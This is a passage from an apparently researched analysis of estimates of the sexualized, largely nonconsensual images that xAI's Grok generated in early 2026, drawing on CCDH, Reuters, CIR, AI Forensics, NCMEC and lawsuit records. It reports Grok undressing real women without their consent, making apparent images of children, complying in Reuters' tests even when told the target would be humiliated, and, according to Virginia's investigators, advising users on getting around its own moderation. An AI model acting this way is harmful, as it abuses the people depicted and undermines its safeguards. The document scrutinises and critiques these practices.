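Bouchaud also estimated the gender of users who had asked for images. A face appeared in 30 percent of their profile pictures, and software judged 83 percent of those faces to be male. The male share was almost the same based on first names, where users gave one. Bouchaud acknowledges that pictures and names are both imperfect guides to gender.

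Most of the images of women in minimal attire probably did not come from women editing their own photos. If men and women requested equally many images per person, women requested about 17 percent of the collection. Even if all of those images showed a woman in minimal attire, they would account for only 17 of the 43 percentage points that such images made up. Men would have requested the rest, about 60 percent of the images of women in minimal attire, and those men were not asking for pictures of themselves. Some may have had the woman's permission or asked for a woman who doesn't exist, and a few very active women could weaken the calculation.

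Gemini recognized a public figure in 6 percent of the images, and Bouchaud concluded that the overwhelming majority probably showed regular users or lesser-known influencers. The questions put to Gemini could not distinguish these people from invented ones.

### Ten minutes of requests on 2 January

Reuters journalists reviewed public posts to Grok over ten minutes around midday, US Eastern time, on Friday 2 January, and counted 102 attempts to edit photos of people so that they would appear to be wearing bikinis. Most of the targets were young women, but a few were men, celebrities or politicians, and one was a monkey. Aaj News carried the full report as *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026).

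Grok fully complied with at least 21 requests and partly with seven more, together 27 percent. This figure is a minimum rather than a good estimate of how often Grok complied, because most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes and in at least one case the journalists couldn't establish what Grok had done.

The 102 attempts also cannot be used to estimate a total. At CCDH's average for the nine busiest days, Grok would have posted about 2,200 sexualized images in ten minutes, but Reuters confirmed only 28 edits. A slow ten minutes would hardly explain a gap that large, so the journalists must have seen only a small part of the traffic. Reuters said it could not determine the full scale of the surge.

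Reuters' count is more useful on consent, because every attempt started from an existing photo. It therefore excludes people Grok invented from a written description, whom CCDH's three million may include. But Reuters could not immediately establish who most of the women were, so it could not ask them whether they had agreed. For most of the 102 cases, one can reasonably infer the lack of consent from how strangers wrote about the women.

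Reuters had direct evidence in one case, that of Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro who had posted a photo of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. Users asked Grok to undress her, and it did. When she protested on X, others asked for more explicit versions.

### Larger collections of requests

The Centre for Information Resilience, a nonprofit research organization, collected requests over one hour on 7 January. According to CIR's *Grok'd*, 1,168 of them concerned images of women and 457 concerned images of men. The researchers classified 98 percent of the requests about women and 66 percent of those about men as sexualized, or about 89 percent of the 1,625 requests combined.

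The share is so high partly because X's limits on data access forced the researchers to search by keyword, and a search for words common in undressing requests will find mostly undressing requests. CIR acknowledges this selection bias. It also describes the 1,625 posts as requests for "abusive imagery" in its main text but as requests for images in general in its annex. The 89 percent therefore can't be compared with CCDH's 65 percent. Oh counted more than 7,700 sexualized images an hour on the same day, so the collection was also far from complete.

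CIR's figures for men are still useful because they include requests for edits that neither CCDH nor the Times would have counted. Many of the requests about men aimed to ridicule or humiliate them, for instance by making them look feminine or like an ethnic caricature. Such an edit can be nonconsensual without being sexual.

Nana Nwachukwu's analysis, which the Guardian reported on, covers fewer posts but sorts them in more detail. *TfGBV-Grok Dataset* (Nwachukwu, 2026) contains 565 records, of which 481 are requests to Grok. The other 84 include comments on the trend, a few harmless uses of Grok and posts in which users shared methods. Nwachukwu classified 418 records as direct requests to remove or replace clothing. That is 74 percent of all records, or 87 percent of the requests if all 418 are among the 481.

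Nwachukwu assembled the collection to document abuse, so she was looking for requests to undress people. The collection can show how users made such requests, but neither percentage describes what users in general asked Grok to do. According to its description, the dataset is also unfinished and may contain classification errors.

The label "nonconsensual" in this dataset comes mostly from reading the requests. In seven records, people report that they or someone else had been targeted, which is the most direct evidence of missing consent. The other records rarely show for certain whether a particular person consented, but it is implausible that hundreds of people had agreed to let strangers publicly undress them in images.

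### People who edited their own pictures

Some of the people in the images had consented to being undressed. Indicator wrote in January that adult content creators seemed to be driving "a sizable part of the visible feed" by asking Grok to undress them in their own pictures, hoping to benefit from the attention. Dazed, a culture magazine, described creators on the subscription site OnlyFans doing the same. Indicator added that some of these creators were AI-generated, so their pictures may show no real person.

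Neither publication counted such posts. "The visible feed" also depends on what X shows a particular reader, and creators with many followers are easier to notice than a stranger's reply under a student's selfie. Their share of the three million could be 5 percent or 25 percent, and the published data aren't enough to tell which.

Some pictures of adult creators were also made without their consent. The Star quotes Mikomi, a costume performance artist who posts erotica. She had told Grok publicly that she did not consent to edits of her photos, but users kept having it alter them. Similarly, many of the teenagers in AI Forensics' collection had asked Grok only for a harmless edit of their own picture, and other users then asked for sexual or degrading versions in the replies.

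The studies of requests therefore support the claim that very many of the images were nonconsensual, probably including most of the sexualized edits of women's photos. They don't support the same claim about all three million images, or any exact percentage. A better estimate would trace a random sample of Grok's images back to the requests and original photos. Bouchaud read some of the requests behind the images of young people, so such tracing was possible for at least part of the material. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this kind for all the sexualized images, and making one gets harder as posts disappear.

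## Images outside the public feed and after the restrictions

The January estimates cover only images that Grok posted publicly on X up to 8 January. Journalists, researchers and regulators have partly documented images made in Grok's private products and images made after that date, using very different kinds of evidence.

### Which images were public

Most coverage omits one of Grok's private products. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) distinguishes the Grok account, the standalone app and website, and "Grok on X", a chat function inside X. Only the account's images are public by default. Other people can see an image from the app, the website or the chat function only if the user shares a link to it.

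The "Edit image" button also took users to a private product, Grok's website, where Grok made the edit. If a user posted the picture on X, it would normally appear under the user's own name. The Times counted images posted by the Grok account, and CCDH's total seems to cover the same posts, so both estimates probably miss pictures made with the button, even those that ended up on X. This is another reason not to attribute all the images in CCDH's total to the one-click editing feature.

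### Private images that outsiders could find

On 7 January, WIRED reported on material from Grok's website that had appeared in Google's search results. heise online noted that such content is not normally public. AI Forensics reviewed about 800 recovered items and found that people were using the website to make fully explicit pornography. The site had offered a "Spicy" mode for adult content, including full nudity, since August 2025, so xAI allowed at least some of this.

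The 800 items are evidence that these images were made, but they are a poor guide to what share of private images were sexual. Researchers could find an item only if it had a link that others could open, and people may create links mostly for certain kinds of pictures. If a tenth of all private images were sexual and users were 20 times as likely to share those as others, sexual images would make up 69 percent of the shared ones. Illegal images could instead be underrepresented, since anyone making them has a good reason not to share a link.

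In its brief of 20 January, AI Forensics described 2,000 user conversations with Grok. The overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics doesn't explain in the brief how it selected the conversations, so this set may have the same bias. Some of the material showed people who looked like minors, and AI Forensics was still finding such images and videos on 19 January. It reported them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organization that flags illegal content.

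The Internet Watch Foundation saw a similar contrast between the public account and the private products. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the foundation judged the dark web images it had found in January to be clearly illegal, "unlike anything it found generated by the Grok chatbot on X". The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reported that the forum users who shared the images said they had used Grok Imagine. If the users were telling the truth, the January estimates leave out an unknown number of the most serious images.

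### The report on Grok's traffic

On 25 June 2026 The Information reported that two recent xAI employees put adult uses at "well over half" of Grok's overall traffic. The estimate, in a passage quoted by Gruber (2026), includes pornographic images and videos, adult role-play chats and other sexual activity. *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think* (Bell, 2026) and the Korean news outlet Herald Business repeated the estimate, relying on the same two employees.

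The estimate measures how much people used Grok, not how many images they made. A long role-play chat can add to traffic without producing any pictures, while a short visit can produce dozens. Calculating the number of images would require knowing Grok's total traffic, the share of adult traffic that involved pictures, and the number of pictures produced in a typical visit. The estimate also doesn't distinguish deepfakes of real people from pornography with invented characters.

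### The fall on X in mid-January

Bikini pictures on X became much rarer within days. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10 percent of the Grok account's images on 13 and 14 January, compared with about half in its first collection. The drop began before X announced its new rules on the 14th, possibly because of an earlier restriction. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that on 8 January it had blocked the account from making sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people.

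The figure is a share, so the number of images showing minimal attire also depends on how many images Grok posted in total, which probably fell sharply. Verified users made 22 percent of the images before X limited the account to paying subscribers, and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making as many images as before, the total would have fallen by 78 percent. With the lower share as well, the number of images showing minimal attire would have fallen by about 96 percent.

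Genevieve Oh's counts are consistent with the first part of this decline. Her hourly figure for sexualized images dropped by about four fifths after the limit, and the loss of non-paying users could explain nearly all of that drop. The block that xAI dates to the same day may therefore have had little effect at first, though too little is known about Oh's method to be sure.

Part of the later fall may reflect a change in the clothing in Grok's images. The New York Times (2026) reported in January that Grok now largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still made images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. CCDH would count the bathing suits as sexualized, but AI Forensics' model may not have classed them as minimal attire. The share of images that CCDH would call sexualized could therefore have fallen less than AI Forensics' figure suggests.

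X reported a smaller improvement. In March it told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that it was unclear what total had been halved. X's figure doesn't necessarily contradict AI Forensics, because X may never have counted many bikini pictures as violations and may have compared different weeks.

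### Reuters' tests of whether Grok would comply

For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (3 February 2026), nine reporters tested Grok after X had announced new limits. According to Gairola's *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (2026), the reporters, based in the United States and Britain, uploaded photos of themselves or colleagues fully clothed. They then privately asked Grok for sexually suggestive or degrading edits.

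When reporters tested Grok, it produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and for 29 of 43 in a second round some days later, according to the security company Malwarebytes. In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated by the pictures. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

The compliance rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but two rounds this small could differ by that much by chance. The Wilson interval is about 70 to 90 percent for the first round and about 53 to 80 percent for the second. These ranges apply only to prompts like the ones the reporters wrote, which were not a random sample of what users ask for.

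The tests measure how often Grok complied with requests, and that rate can stay high even when the number of images falls sharply. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a version of the Reuters report, noted that the public account was "no longer producing the same flood of sexualized imagery". Estimating the number of images from a rate of 67 percent would also require knowing how many such requests users were making, which Reuters had no way to find out.

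The results cast doubt on xAI's statement to the Canadian commissioner that on 14 January it had extended its block on sexualized deepfakes to the app, the website and the chat function. Reuters' reporters still got such images in private after X announced its curbs, and PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* reported that week that the change had not stopped the separate app from generating explicit images. If xAI did extend the block that day, it was far from complete.

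### Images still online in April and June

Later investigations mostly looked at what people could still find online. In April, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, cited an NBC News investigation that had found dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos (NCOSE, 2026). X responded that it prohibits users from making nonconsensual explicit deepfakes and from using its tools to undress real people.

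In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of well-known women, made without their consent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some of the material had appeared on X only days earlier. The site hides when an image was made, so viewers cannot tell old images from new ones there.

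These counts of hosted images establish that the material was available, but they can't give a rate of production, because an image made in January could still have been online in June. After WIRED contacted the companies, the images disappeared from the site, which lowered the number hosted without changing how many Grok had made. Grok's website keeps images private by default, so the links WIRED checked may be a small and unusual part of the total.

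Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that such pictures had become noticeably rarer on X. That agrees with AI Forensics' figures for mid-January, although WIRED gave no figure for the decline. WIRED also found fully explicit videos of women who appeared to be invented. Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, so deepfakes of real people could decline while the amount of pornography remains large or even grows.

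IBTimes UK also wrote that CCDH had estimated three million "explicit" images, but CCDH's word was "sexualized". The difference matters because the private products did produce explicit material, which CCDH did not count.

### The September findings on images of children

On 11 September 2026 The New York Times reported that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that fights child sexual exploitation, had identified 65 cases in which Grok generated sexualized or exploitative images of children. Some were altered photos of known abuse victims. The Times also reported that it had itself found more than 75 images on X between January and June that had already been flagged as abuse material, according to the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*.

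The 65 cases are images made, according to PCWPlus, before X tightened its restrictions, so they are not evidence of what Grok did later in the year. But Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *X continues to host CSAM content* that the Centre had found that Grok "continues to generate banned content". The 65 are a minimum because they are confirmed cases, not an estimate. If they came from the public account during the surge, some may also be among CCDH's estimated 23,000, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

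Users had uploaded the more than 75 images to X, and some stayed up long enough to collect hundreds of views. Other people had already flagged these images, so X could in principle have recognized them as known material. The finding is therefore a test of X's moderation and does not add to the count of images Grok produced.

PCWPlus made a larger mistake when it wrote that Grok had created millions of sexualized images of minors. The January estimates of millions cover images of people of all ages.

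### No new count by late November

In the latest large development, Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies in November over sexual images made with Grok, as Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported. X replied that some users had found ways to misuse Grok Imagine "earlier this year" and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten the protections, according to Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026). Neither article gives a new estimate of how many images Grok made. Harrison Dupré still refers to "millions of nonconsensual sexualized images" and links to the Times article from January.

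### Why three million in eleven days is not 100 million a year

CCDH's estimate averages about 273,000 sexualized images a day over eleven days. Those days were a peak, so extending that rate to a full year, which gives almost 100 million images, would overstate the annual total. Before 31 December, Grok posted roughly 35,000 images a day in total, about an eighth of CCDH's daily average for sexualized images alone. After 8 January, far fewer people could use the public account to make images, and within a week a much smaller share of its images showed people in minimal attire.

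Downloads of the app also fell, from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to figures from the analysis firm AppMagic in IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'*. Downloads count only new installations, so people who already had the app could have been making more images than before. By June, however, xAI had also stopped non-paying users from generating images and videos in the Imagine section of the app and website.

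CCDH's method could produce a yearly total for the public account if researchers had the number of images Grok posted each month and a random sample from each month, with every sample sorted by the same definition. Nobody seems to have published these monthly data. Only xAI has access to all the images made in the app and on the website. When the Canadian commissioner asked xAI to estimate how many harmful or nonconsensual deepfakes of adults and minors Grok had generated, the company answered that it had no reliable way to do so for the app and website.

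## Company and police records, and how courts and officials used the estimate

xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to estimate harmful deepfakes, but it was referring only to the app and the website. Those posted by the Grok account on X should be easier to count. X runs the platform, so it could draw a larger random sample than CCDH did, possibly including posts that disappeared before outsiders could collect them. But nobody with access to X's records seems to have publicly confirmed or disputed either the three million or the 23,000 estimate.

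### What the companies said about volume

X has probably counted sexual content violations by Grok, because it told the commissioner that they had fallen by about half. It does not seem to have published the counts from before or after the fall. Its count would probably be much lower than CCDH's, because a bikini picture could meet CCDH's definition without breaking X's rules.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November, and SpaceXSI again replied without giving a number. It called attempts to create nonconsensual sexual images "a serious crime" and said it was adjusting its safeguards as abusers changed tactics, according to *Virginia, Oregon attorneys general lodge suits over Grok images* (So, 2026). The company has also sued users in federal court at least three times over such material. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who leads AI policy at SpaceX, told a New York City Council hearing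 that the company had suitable protections, according to *Virginia suit cites more than 20,000 images of children* (AiSeek, 2026), an apparently machine-written news summary. These replies address blame and the quality of the safeguards but don't address the estimate.

The lack of a denial is weak evidence that the estimate is roughly right. The company had already sued CCDH over earlier research, so it had good reason to publish a much lower figure if it had one. But it was facing investigations and lawsuits in several countries, and lawyers often advise clients in that position not to give any figure, even a favorable one.

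A lawsuit could eventually reveal the numbers, because US courts can order a company to hand over internal records before trial. Four plaintiffs have brought a proposed class action against xAI in federal court in San José, California. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the company asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and wants to move it to Texas. A pause would probably delay any release of records.

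### Reports to the US clearinghouse

The largest official numbers xAI has given are counts of its reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for suspected online child sexual exploitation. US law requires online services to report suspected cases to NCMEC's CyberTipline. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into how well eight companies, including xAI, reported such cases.

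Grassley (2026) asked Musk what feedback the company had received from NCMEC, and how it was improving its reports and the location information in them. He did not ask how many images Grok had made. Fernández (2026), xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, replied on 22 April that xAI had submitted over 135,000 reports in 2025 and over 127,000 so far in 2026. He did not mention the surge on X or CCDH's estimate.

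Those totals average about 370 reports a day in 2025 and 1,130 a day in 2026, roughly three times as many. The increase may reflect the surge, since only the last three days of 2025 fall within CCDH's study period, but xAI was also changing how it reported.

NCMEC found that more than 90 percent of xAI's reports in 2025 contained too little information about the user for the police to act on, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). NCMEC raised the problem with X Corp., and xAI then resubmitted its past reports with more detail. Fernández wrote that by 10 January xAI had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users.

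It is unclear whether the 127,000 reports include any of these resubmissions. If they include one for each of the 28,255 users, the remaining reports come to about 880 a day, more than twice the 2025 rate. If they include four for each user, only about 14,000 reports would be new, and the daily rate would have fallen from its 2025 level.

The subject of the reports matters even more. In 2025 NCMEC received 1.5 million reports from all companies that involved both generative AI and child sexual exploitation. The Senate Judiciary Committee published this breakdown:

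| What the reports concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports from Amazon AI Services with no information police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| AI involved, but not clear how | over 133,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and tried to create CSAM with text prompts | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that companies found in AI training data | over 12,000 |
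| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, including exploitative chats | over 3,000 |

A report can therefore concern an old abuse image that somebody uploaded, a failed attempt, or a chat. The breakdown separates out only Amazon's reports, so it doesn't show how many of xAI's 135,000 reports concerned images that Grok had produced. The form's "Generative AI" checkbox doesn't help much either, because companies use it to mean different things, according to a researcher writing for Stanford CIS, an internet law center at Stanford University.

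NCMEC warns in *Data Insights* that its figures represent "only a level of reporting" and do not measure how common a crime is. A company that searches harder will report more, even if the amount of abuse stays the same. The 127,000 reports therefore neither confirm nor contradict CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children, many of which may not have been illegal or reportable.

X has said publicly that it suspended more than 4.5 million accounts in a year, apparently 2024, and reported "hundreds of thousands" of images to NCMEC, according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*. These figures predate the surge and mainly concern known material that users uploaded.

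### Police investigations

Ireland's police, the Garda Síochána, said on 14 January that they had 200 investigations involving images made with Grok. By 3 March there were 244, of which about half, or about 120, related to child sexual abuse material. Some accounts describe all 200 of the January investigations as child abuse cases, which is hard to reconcile with the March figure unless the police had closed or reclassified many of them.

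The ratio of three million images to 244 investigations is meaningless. A woman may make one complaint about 50 altered pictures of herself, and a picture of several people may lead to several complaints. Many people never learn that a picture of them exists, and others decide not to go to the police. The investigations also cover only one country, while CCDH sampled images from around the world and has no breakdown by country. The investigations may also include images from the app or website, or from outside CCDH's eleven days.

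About half of the Irish investigations concerned child abuse material, while images that appeared to show children made up less than 1 percent of the sexualized images in CCDH's sample. Both figures can be right, because people are much more likely to report a sexual picture of a child than a bikini picture of an adult, and the police are more likely to pursue it. If CCDH's share also held for the images behind the Irish complaints, an image of a child would have been about 130 times as likely as any other to lead to an investigation.

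French prosecutors may have better data. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a wider investigation that covers sexual deepfakes, and summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, which he did not attend. They do not seem to have published a count of Grok's images.

### Regulators did not need a total

Much of the official response began before CCDH and Conger and colleagues published their estimates on 22 January, so these early decisions cannot have relied on them. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed a day later, and Ofcom opened its British investigation on 12 January. On 16 January Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

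The European Commission announced its investigation on 26 January, four days after the estimates appeared. The timing doesn't show that the estimates influenced its decision, though the Commission may well have known of them. French ministers had already asked on 2 January for a check of X's compliance with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission doesn't need to know how many images Grok posted to examine whether X did this.

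The Privacy Commissioner of Canada came closest to getting an official number. The commissioner asked xAI for one but did not get it, and still found against the companies. The commissioner, Ofcom and the European Commission do not seem to have published their own counts of Grok's images.

On 23 January, the day after the estimates came out, 35 US attorneys general wrote to xAI. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* lists what they wanted the company to explain: how it would make Grok incapable of producing illegal images, remove those it had already produced, act against users who had made them, and let everyone on X control edits of their content. The list does not include a request for a count, but xAI would have to find the existing images before it could remove them, so a serious attempt to comply would have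 given it at least a partial count.

### The estimate in Congress and in court

The estimates reached Congress within two weeks. The House Judiciary Committee's record for 4 February 2026 reprints the article by Conger and colleagues, which reports the two estimates separately and gives the dates and main steps of each. A committee can add an article to its record without checking it, so the reprint is not official confirmation of either figure.

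On 23 November, Virginia sued SpaceX, X Corp. and other Musk companies in the Richmond circuit court under the state's Consumer Protection Act. According to AiSeek, the complaint cites CCDH's study for the claim that Grok generated millions of sexualized images, more than 20,000 of them of children. Oregon sued the same day in Multnomah County under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act. AiSeek attributes the citation only to Virginia's complaint, so it is unclear whether Oregon also relies on the estimate.

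Both states argue that the companies harmed consumers by launching Grok without proper safeguards, according to an Associated Press report published by OPB, *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Baltimore had sued in March under its own consumer protection ordinance (*Complaint*, 2026).

Virginia wrote that X "was flooded with sexualized content — primarily of women". That fits the AI Forensics collection, where most of the people in minimal attire were women. Virginia also alleges that the companies' choices led to a proliferation of CSAM. CCDH's figure is weaker support for that allegation because it is not a count of illegal images.

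According to AiSeek, the state's own investigators found that Grok moderated images inconsistently and even advised users on getting around the moderation. These findings support the claim that the companies misled people about safeguards more directly than a worldwide total does. A large number of images suggests that safeguards were weak, but it can't show what the companies had promised.

According to So, Virginia wants $2,500 for each "willful violation" and plans to present the number of violations at trial. If each of CCDH's three million images counted as one violation, the penalty would be $7.5 billion. That is very unlikely, because the alleged offense is misleading consumers. The Virginia Attorney General's *Recent Press Releases* (2026) describes the suit as seeking justice for "the millions of Virginians" with X accounts who were misled about the platform's safety, so the court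 would more plausibly count misleading statements or affected consumers than images. CCDH also has no figure for how many images showed Virginians or reached them.

An estimate cited in a complaint is one side's allegation, not a finding, and neither state's case had reached a ruling on the allegations by late November. If Virginia wanted to prove the total at trial, it would probably need a witness who could explain the method and answer questions about it. The companies' lawyers could then ask for the AI tool's separate precision and recall figures, which would show more about the accuracy of the three million estimate than anything the lawsuits have produced so far.

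### Errors in retelling

Some of the most common mistakes about the estimate concern consent. The AI incident database run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry titled *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, which puts the number of nonconsensual images at around three million. CCDH's figure covers sexualized images, whether or not anyone had consented. The entry also calls the images "sexually explicit", although CCDH's definition includes ordinary swimwear, and it extends the period to 9 January, one day after CCDH's study ended.

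An AI system wrote the entry, as its label states, and the OECD warns readers not to present the database's content as the OECD's official view. Writing that "according to the OECD" Grok made three million nonconsensual images would misstate both the organization's position and the research.

A story from the technology site Mashable changed the dates, which matters even more. According to the version reposted as Creative Collaboration's *Grok still produces millions of sexualized images despite guardrails* (2026), Grok made the three million images during "a 10-day period following xAI's supposed crackdown". But CCDH's study period ended on 8 January, just as X was introducing its first limit.

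Because of the error, images made before the restrictions look like evidence that the restrictions failed. Reuters' later tests are good evidence that they failed for private use, but the estimate of three million images is not.

The same story credits the figures to CCDH and a "joint investigation" by The New York Times, but there was no joint investigation. Conger and colleagues presented their own review and CCDH's as separate estimates. Readers may therefore think there was only one study and miss that two teams using different methods each found millions of images.

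Creative Collaboration also gives the Times figure as 1.8 million images that were "sexual in nature", without mentioning that it covers only women. This omission makes the figure seem to contradict CCDH's estimate of three million. Creative Collaboration also wrongly describes CCDH as testing responses from the one-click editing tool, when CCDH only sampled pictures that the Grok account had already posted.

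Reports on the November lawsuits introduced smaller distortions. AiSeek gives the study period as "between December 2025 and January 2026". A reader could take this to mean two full months, which would make the pace seem about a sixth of what CCDH estimated. AiSeek also describes the images as "depicting" children, while CCDH wrote that they appeared to.

So wrote that Grok's ability to make explicit images became evident soon after it "launched its image generation and editing functions in December 2025". OPB reported a narrower claim by Virginia, that the companies made those features available to all users that month. Grok had already answered requests to undress women in May 2025.
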